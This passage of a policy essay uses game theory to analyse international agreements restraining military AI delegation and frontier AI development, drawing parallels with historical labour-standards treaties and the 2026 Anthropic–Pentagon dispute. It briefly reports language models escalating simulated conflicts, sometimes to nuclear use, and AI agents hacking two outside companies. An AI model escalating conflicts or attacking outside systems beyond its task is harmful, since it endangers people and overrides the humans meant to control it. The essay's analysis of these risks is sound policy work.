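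Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Amodei three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March, he formally declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. An April court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's refusal prompted the decision.

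Courts have disagreed about the government's designation. In August, a federal judge in California set it aside, calling the record meant to justify the government's actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

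Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans raise different strategic questions. Amodei argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence. If he is right about reliability, a country loses nothing by holding back for now, whatever its rivals do. This makes the situation a harmony game, but only until the systems improve. Mass surveillance of Americans does mostly domestic harm and would bring little advantage over China or Russia, so an arms race is a weak argument for allowing it.

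The Pentagon objected to a company setting any limits at all. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Common Dreams, dismissed reports about the Pentagon's intentions as fake and said it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case better by arguing that armed forces that depend on a supplier need to know in advance that it will not refuse a lawful use. The military could meet that need by choosing another supplier, without punishing the first one.

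Two of the appeals judges worried about AI itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling AI "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas saying the model remained unpredictable. They treated these concerns as a reason to let the government exclude Claude, but they are at least as good a reason not to let such a system choose targets.

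The judges also weighed Anthropic's losses against the needs of a military at war. The court's April order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, described the company's side as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". One supplier's restraint changes the country's choice only if the other suppliers also refuse. A company that holds back alone can lose its contracts while the military switches to another provider, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon make that switch.

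### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries. In November 2026, they agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument and to decide afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

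Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused to accept the verb "negotiate". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that delegates settled on "elaborate" instead, and that the reluctant states include those that have the technology.

The division fits the payoffs. A country with no prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons has a loss to fear (l) and hardly anything to gain (g), so, unlike a military power, it would give up almost nothing under a ban. In the 1920s, France and Italy offered to limit working hours if named rivals did the same, which was evidence that they preferred mutual restraint to mutual defection. The American and Russian positions in Geneva, as these outlets report them, contain no such offer. Both powers may be in a deadlock over these weapons, or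 they may be in a prisoner's dilemma and doubt that anyone could verify a ban.

### Could delegation make a country weaker?

A military that holds back from delegating to AI while its rivals go ahead loses a lot only if delegation works. A weapon that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition and may kill the army's own soldiers, and an opponent who learns how it recognises targets can fool it with decoys. According to National Security Journal, Russia's Lancet-3 drones performed so inconsistently that developers turned to simpler wire-guided models. Russia thus gave up some delegation for purely military reasons.

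In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers, and they warn that racing would make nuclear war more likely. If they are right, the prize for the winner is smaller and the shared harm larger, and both changes favour restraint. Their argument is stronger for countries that can retaliate with nuclear weapons than for those that cannot. Even without the threat of complete domination by AI, a country such as Ukraine has reason to want drones that hit their targets.

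Automated forces might also start or widen a war that neither government wanted. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had five language models act as the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now far out of date, and a simulation can't show how often AI would escalate a real crisis. But speed is a danger even with better models, because two systems that respond to each other within seconds leave no time for leaders to talk.

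The effect on the game depends on whether one country or both must delegate before the danger appears. Suppose the risk of accidental war arises only if both countries automate their forces, and that it lowers each country's payoff by 35. In the first row of the earlier table, the payoff when both delegate (P) then falls from −3 to −38, which is worse than the −30 a country gets when only its rival delegates (S). This changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken, in which each country wants to delegate only if the other will not.

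Jervis describes the same shift in crises where war would be the worst outcome for both sides, and each tries to convince the other that it will not back down. A driver in a game of chicken can do this by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A government could do it by letting AI return fire and making that hard to undo. If its rival believed the commitment, the rival would keep its own people in charge. If both governments made this commitment at once, each counting on the other to back down, the result would be the war they both wanted to avoid.

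### Working hours under threat of war

Military stakes can affect labour standards as well as AI, at least where working hours are concerned. In June 1936, France's left-wing Popular Front government introduced a 40-hour week. Two years later, with Germany rearming, Prime Minister Édouard Daladier called for longer hours, especially in defence industries. In November 1938, his finance minister, Paul Reynaud, issued decrees that ended the five-day week and made overtime cheaper, so that employers could move towards 48 hours. Trade unions called a general strike for 30 November, and the government defeated it.

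Daladier argued, as proponents of military AI do today, that a country that restrains itself while its rival arms will regret it. He could also point to economic harm. Jérémie Cohen-Setton, Joshua Hausman and Johannes Wieland found in *Supply-Side Policies in the Depression* (2017) that the 40-hour law contributed to the stagnation of French output. France had once offered to observe the eight-hour convention if Germany and Britain did too, but it could not fall back on that convention because Germany had announced its withdrawal from the ILO in 1933.

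In British munitions factories during the First World War, some employees worked 70 hours a week or more. John Pencavel, in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), reanalysed records that government investigators had collected at the time, mostly about women. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each further hour added less, and working 70 hours instead of 56 exhausted people while producing little more.

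Pencavel's results help explain why the French change was easier to defend. A move from 40 to 48 hours lies within the range where output rose in proportion to hours, so it could have raised output per worker by up to 20 per cent. This assumes that the pattern held two decades later in a different country, and that French factories had enough machines and materials to keep workers busy.

A threat of war raises the value of extra arms but does not change how many arms an extra hour produces. Suppose that each additional 1 per cent of output is worth 0.1 to a country in peacetime and 3 under threat, and that longer hours do domestic harm of 5:

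| Change in hours | Extra output | Value in peacetime | Value under threat | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 48 | 20% | 2 | 60 | 5 |
| 56 to 70 | 1% | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |

The first change is a mistake in peacetime but an easy choice under threat. The second is a mistake either way, though a frightened government might make it. So a general who wants AI to choose targets needs to show that it chooses them well, however dangerous the enemy is.

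Labour protections could also be restored. Many British industries adopted a week of about 48 hours in 1919, and the factories only had to send people home earlier. An army that had replaced its targeting staff with software would have to train new staff before people could take over again, like the government that dismissed its tax inspectors.

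## Which of the two races is easier to stop by agreement?

Falling behind in AI could harm a country far more than losing clothing orders, but larger stakes don't by themselves make an agreement harder to reach. As in the model by Abraham and colleagues, multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which game the countries are playing. It also doesn't change the conditions for cooperation, which depend on ratios. In the labour example that was an assurance game, a country should hold back if it thought the probability of its rival doing the same was more than one-third. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, the threshold would still be one-third, because the country's potential gain and loss from trusting its rival would grow by the same factor.

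Larger stakes matter if some payoffs grow more than others. Military competition, for example, raises what a country can win from its rival without raising the domestic harm in proportion. Larger stakes also matter if something outside the game stays the same size. A trade penalty worth 2 would stop a country from cheating to gain 1, but not from cheating to gain 1,000. But if inspections cost the same however much is at stake, larger stakes can make an agreement easier to enforce, because countries with more to lose can afford more inspections.

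### How patient do governments have to be?

In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a government does best to cheat even if it trusts its rival. Repeated dealings can change this, because the rival may retaliate later against a government that cheats now. For example, two countries might each promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and to defect for good if the other cheats. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

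Let δ (delta) be a government's patience, meaning the value it places today on a payoff of 1 next year. A government that keeps the agreement gets R every year, which is worth R / (1 − δ) today. One that cheats gets T in the first year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if δ is at least (T − R) / (T − P). The earlier examples give these thresholds:

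| Prisoner's dilemma | T | R | P | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour protections | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.25 |
| AI delegation | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0.67 |
| Military rivals that both want to dominate | 27 | 0 | −3 | 0.90 |

None of these examples includes a shared harm, so the threshold simplifies to 1 − (h − b) / g. A country that cuts labour protections loses 3 at home and gains 4 from its rival, so the threshold is 1/4. A country that delegates to AI loses only 2 at home, because the direct gain offsets most of the harm, and gains 6 from its rival, so the threshold is 2/3. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why countries may need more patience to keep an agreement on delegation, even if delegation does more harm. As the direct gain approaches the harm, the threshold approaches 1. If the direct gain exceeds the harm, the game is a deadlock.

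Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If a government's patience is 0.9, the labour agreement in the table survives even if cheating goes unnoticed for 13 years, but the delegation agreement fails if cheating goes unnoticed for four years. Insecurity in office also makes cheating more attractive, because it lowers patience. A minister who has a 50 per cent chance of losing office within a year, and doesn't care what happens after leaving, has a patience of at most 0.5. A patience of 0.5 is enough to sustain the labour agreement but not the delegation agreement.

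### When cheating once is enough

These calculations assume that a country can take away the cheater's advantage once it discovers the cheating. Abraham and colleagues point out that this may not be true of artificial general intelligence, because its arrival ends the game. A country that cheats and develops it first may never face punishment.

Suppose a year of cheating has a chance q of winning an advantage that the rival can never undo, so that the cheater gets T for ever. Restraint then requires δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With a patience of 0.9, the labour agreement holds as long as q is below 72 per cent, while the delegation agreement needs q to be below 26 per cent. If q is above one-third, the delegation agreement fails however patient the parties are.

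A country that has lost orders can usually compete for them again, although some advantages in trade last because suppliers gather around the factories that win the first orders. A ministry that delegates to AI late can also partly catch up. The danger of a permanent advantage is greater in frontier AI development, or with a weapon that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, with no punishment. Restraint must then bring a higher payoff than accelerating in the rounds before AGI arrives. In their prisoner's dilemma with a shared harm of 1, a country gains 0.6 by accelerating alone. Steady development has to yield only 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but 0.6 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Governments that want an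 agreement of this kind should therefore make it while AGI still seems far off.

### Answering in kind

An agreement needs a threat that a government would carry out. Hyde contrasts labour standards with tariffs. If a country breaks its promise to lower a tariff, its partner can refuse to lower its own, so the agreement enforces itself. But if Bangladesh goes back on a promise to end child labour, he writes, it "accomplishes nothing" for India to put its own children to work.

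This follows from the payoffs in Hyde's stag hunt, where a hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunters do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, retaliation would work better, because India would win back the orders and Bangladesh would lose 4. But much of the harm would fall on Indian children, and Pakistan would lose orders too, although it had kept its promise. A tariff can target only the country that cheated.

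If a country secretly resumes frontier AI development during an agreed pause, an obvious response for its rival is to resume too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that agree to pause. With his illustrative payoffs, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by resuming development and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so the cheater should expect it to resume.

The leader's threat to race if the follower cheats is not believable when racing is too dangerous. In another of Gan's scenarios, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than join the race, and the follower can work this out. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause had made a race safe enough. Greater fear of AI can therefore make governments want a pause more while making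 it harder to enforce.

Retaliating with civilian delegation is more like retaliating with child labour. A government that handed its courts to AI because a rival had done so would harm its own citizens, and might be unable to bring the judges back once the rival gave in. Replacing the judges would also take years, whereas an AI company can restart a training run quickly.

### Two players or two hundred?

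Hyde uses laboratory experiments to ask how many countries an agreement can include. In stag hunts run by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, pairs of players nearly always reached the outcome that was best for both. Groups of 14 to 16 had all settled on the lowest possible choice after three rounds. Knez and Camerer found that even groups of six routinely ended up with the worst outcome. In another experiment, a leader urged everybody in the group to make the best choice. This hardly affected the results, although pairs credited their leaders with success and groups of nine or ten blamed theirs for failure.

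Suppose a stag hunt has Menashe's payoffs, one defection ruins the hunt, and the players decide independently. In a pair, a player needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will cooperate. The confidence needed in each of the other players rises to about 92 per cent in a group of six and 97 per cent in a group of 16.

Unlike most of these players, diplomats can talk for years and watch what other countries do. In his 2022 article, Hyde notes that small groups in laboratories can sustain cooperation without sanctions if they can communicate and observe one another. He therefore favours bilateral labour agreements, which could build trust that later spreads to more countries. But he admits that the ones he studied had no meaningful successes and no practical means of enforcement. A large country outside an agreement can also ruin it. If China undercut everyone else's wages, he writes,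 it would be very difficult to persuade India or Bangladesh to raise theirs.

The frontier AI race looks easier to stop by this count, since the United States and China lead the field and their governments could negotiate with each other. But each government would have to control several companies, and neither can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, and if a third country could turn one into a serious competitor, an agreement between the two governments would not be enough.

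The race to delegate has far more players. Every government can replace officials with AI, and so can every company that rents or downloads a model. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, any of the 128 countries can block a decision. A treaty on AI in courts or tax offices would need similarly wide membership, although a few suppliers might be able to enforce some limits through their terms of use. An agreement between the two leading countries could slow the arrival of better AI but still leave every other country free to delegate to existing AI.

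### The 2026 calls to pace frontier AI

In 2026, people who build AI began to offer conditional restraint, much as France and Italy had done over working hours. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down.

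The statement reported in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* explains that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped with the wording. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was cautious about timing, saying only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

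Axios calls this situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be an assurance game, because it is unclear from the statement whether a company would still want to speed ahead if it could count on all the others to slow down.

More specific proposals followed in September. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, without waiting for governments. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

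*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps with different conditions. The first is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. The second is a common speed limit for companies in democratic countries, which needs government support because parts of it are legally difficult. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, if anyone can verify that they comply. Only the first step was an unconditional offer, and it makes Anthropic easier to inspect but doesn't slow it down. OpenAI did make a real sacrifice when it briefly stopped training after its AI agents hacked two outside companies in July.

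In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Most calls to pace AI concern how fast companies build it, but these limits would also restrict delegation by keeping people involved in AI research. By June, Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code.

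Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, criticised the plans and sided with President Trump, who was posting that week about winning the race. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief listed complaints of naivety towards China, virtue signalling and regulatory capture, along with the complaint that the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could stop itself. That last complaint does not account for the competitive pressure that the statement describes. The complaint about regulatory capture is stronger. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who expect government intervention mainly to protect established companies. If a slowdown would keep new competitors out, the leading companies' support for it is weaker evidence that the public would benefit.

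Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how much it would lose by falling slightly behind. He asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If it wouldn't, l is smaller than Amodei supposes, and the United States can accept more risk to get an agreement.

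The United States could also start by regulating its own companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. In Gan's model, the outcome depends heavily on the choice of rule. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. A rule that limits research to 5 per cent of the leader's computing power throughout, and reserves 25 per cent for safety, lowers the chance to 41 per cent.

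### Why a pause gets harder to check

Amodei's third step depends on verification, and Gan's main result is that verification becomes harder as a pause goes on. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's advances. This source disappears as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

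During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their total computing power doubles every six months. The later in the pause the follower starts cheating, the more computing power it can use and the faster it can catch up, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. This leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond.

Each country must decide whether enough inspection to deter the other is worth its cost. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 (R) if both keep the agreement. A country that cheats gets 1.0 (P) if the other catches it in time and 3.2 (T) if not. It will therefore keep the agreement if its chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent. This threshold is (T − R) / (T − P), the same ratio that gives the patience an agreement needs. By this formula, the labour example needs a 25 per cent chance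 of detection and the delegation example 67 per cent.

As the time for responding shrinks, the countries have to inspect more intensively to keep the chance at 32 per cent:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from the agreement after paying for inspection | Payoff without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
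| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than the agreement is worth. The agreement would last until month 31.8 if inspection cost half as much, and would never start if inspection cost twice as much. A country that needs two months to restart its own programme loses eight months of cooperation. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

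Rivals with equal computing power have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. The agreement would then never start at the original cost of inspection, though it could at half that cost.

Gan does not present these dates as forecasts, and he chose the payoffs and inspection costs himself. Inspectors in his model never raise a false alarm, and even at the 32 per cent threshold a country that cheats has a 68 per cent chance of going undetected. He also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in his simulation a leader that waits out a 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced AI first. A treaty could also limit the growth in computing power. If both countries stopped adding chips, the follower would need more than 12 months to catch up, and that time would no longer shrink as the pause went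 on.

In his model, larger stakes can also help. If all four payoffs were ten times larger and the cost of inspection stayed the same, the countries could pay for ten times as much inspection and manage with about three weeks to respond instead of nearly seven months.

Inspecting factories doesn't get harder in this way, but it has never been easy. Hyde describes a campaign against child labour in the football industry of Sialkot, Pakistan. The ILO and UNICEF declared the industry free of child labour, but other reports disagreed about whether the work had moved to India and whether the children had gone to school or into worse jobs. Limits on delegation would raise similar problems. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell whether a judge has thought about a ruling that AI drafted or just signed it. A government could also keep the limits on paper and stop enforcing them, as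 with labour laws.

### Penalties and payments

If neither patience nor retaliation in kind is enough, other countries can punish a cheat through trade. Hyde notes that world trade rules forbid raising tariffs on a partner because of its low labour standards. But rich countries may attach conditions to the tariff preferences they give poor ones. Indonesia doubled its minimum wage after the United States threatened to withdraw such preferences.

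Penalties work best when a government knows how to avoid them. Hyde criticises American anti-dumping tariffs on Vietnamese catfish, which rested on a finding that Vietnam was not a market economy. Vietnam couldn't escape the tariffs by changing any one labour practice, so they protected American fish farmers without helping Vietnamese workers. He would trust a penalty more if it followed a ruling by the ILO or by Vietnam's peers.

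Trade penalties are large compared with what a country gains by cutting a labour protection. The clothing exporter in the earlier example gained $100 million a year by cutting alone, and losing all its foreign orders would cost it $900 million. If it kept the protection and delegated to AI instead, losing those orders would cost it $800 million. That is slightly more than the direct gain of $700 million that Acemoglu's figures imply, but only a ninth of the $7.2 billion gain on the larger estimate.

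China and the United States are also much harder to punish than a clothing exporter. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The threat works only if the United States would drop it in return for an agreement. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. If the controls stay whatever China does, they give it no reason to sign. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) had also called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead, which is close to the deal that Salib expects China to reject.

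Gan finds that if the leader would win 55 per cent of a contested race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. Compensating the follower could make second place more acceptable and reverse some of this effect. Rich countries could similarly pay poor ones to accept labour standards that would otherwise leave them worse off, although Hyde observes that the present system has no money for this.

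The choice of what to offer a country in return for its agreement matters more in AI than in labour standards. Money or tariff-free access for clothing doesn't make it easier for a poor country to break a labour agreement later. Advanced chips would appeal to China, but they would also shorten the time it needed to catch up in secret. The United States could instead offer the use of its AI models for medicine or industry, which would share the benefits without supplying the hardware to train a rival. Such an offer would encourage China to delegate more work to AI, so it could help to slow the race to develop AI while speeding up the race to delegate to it.
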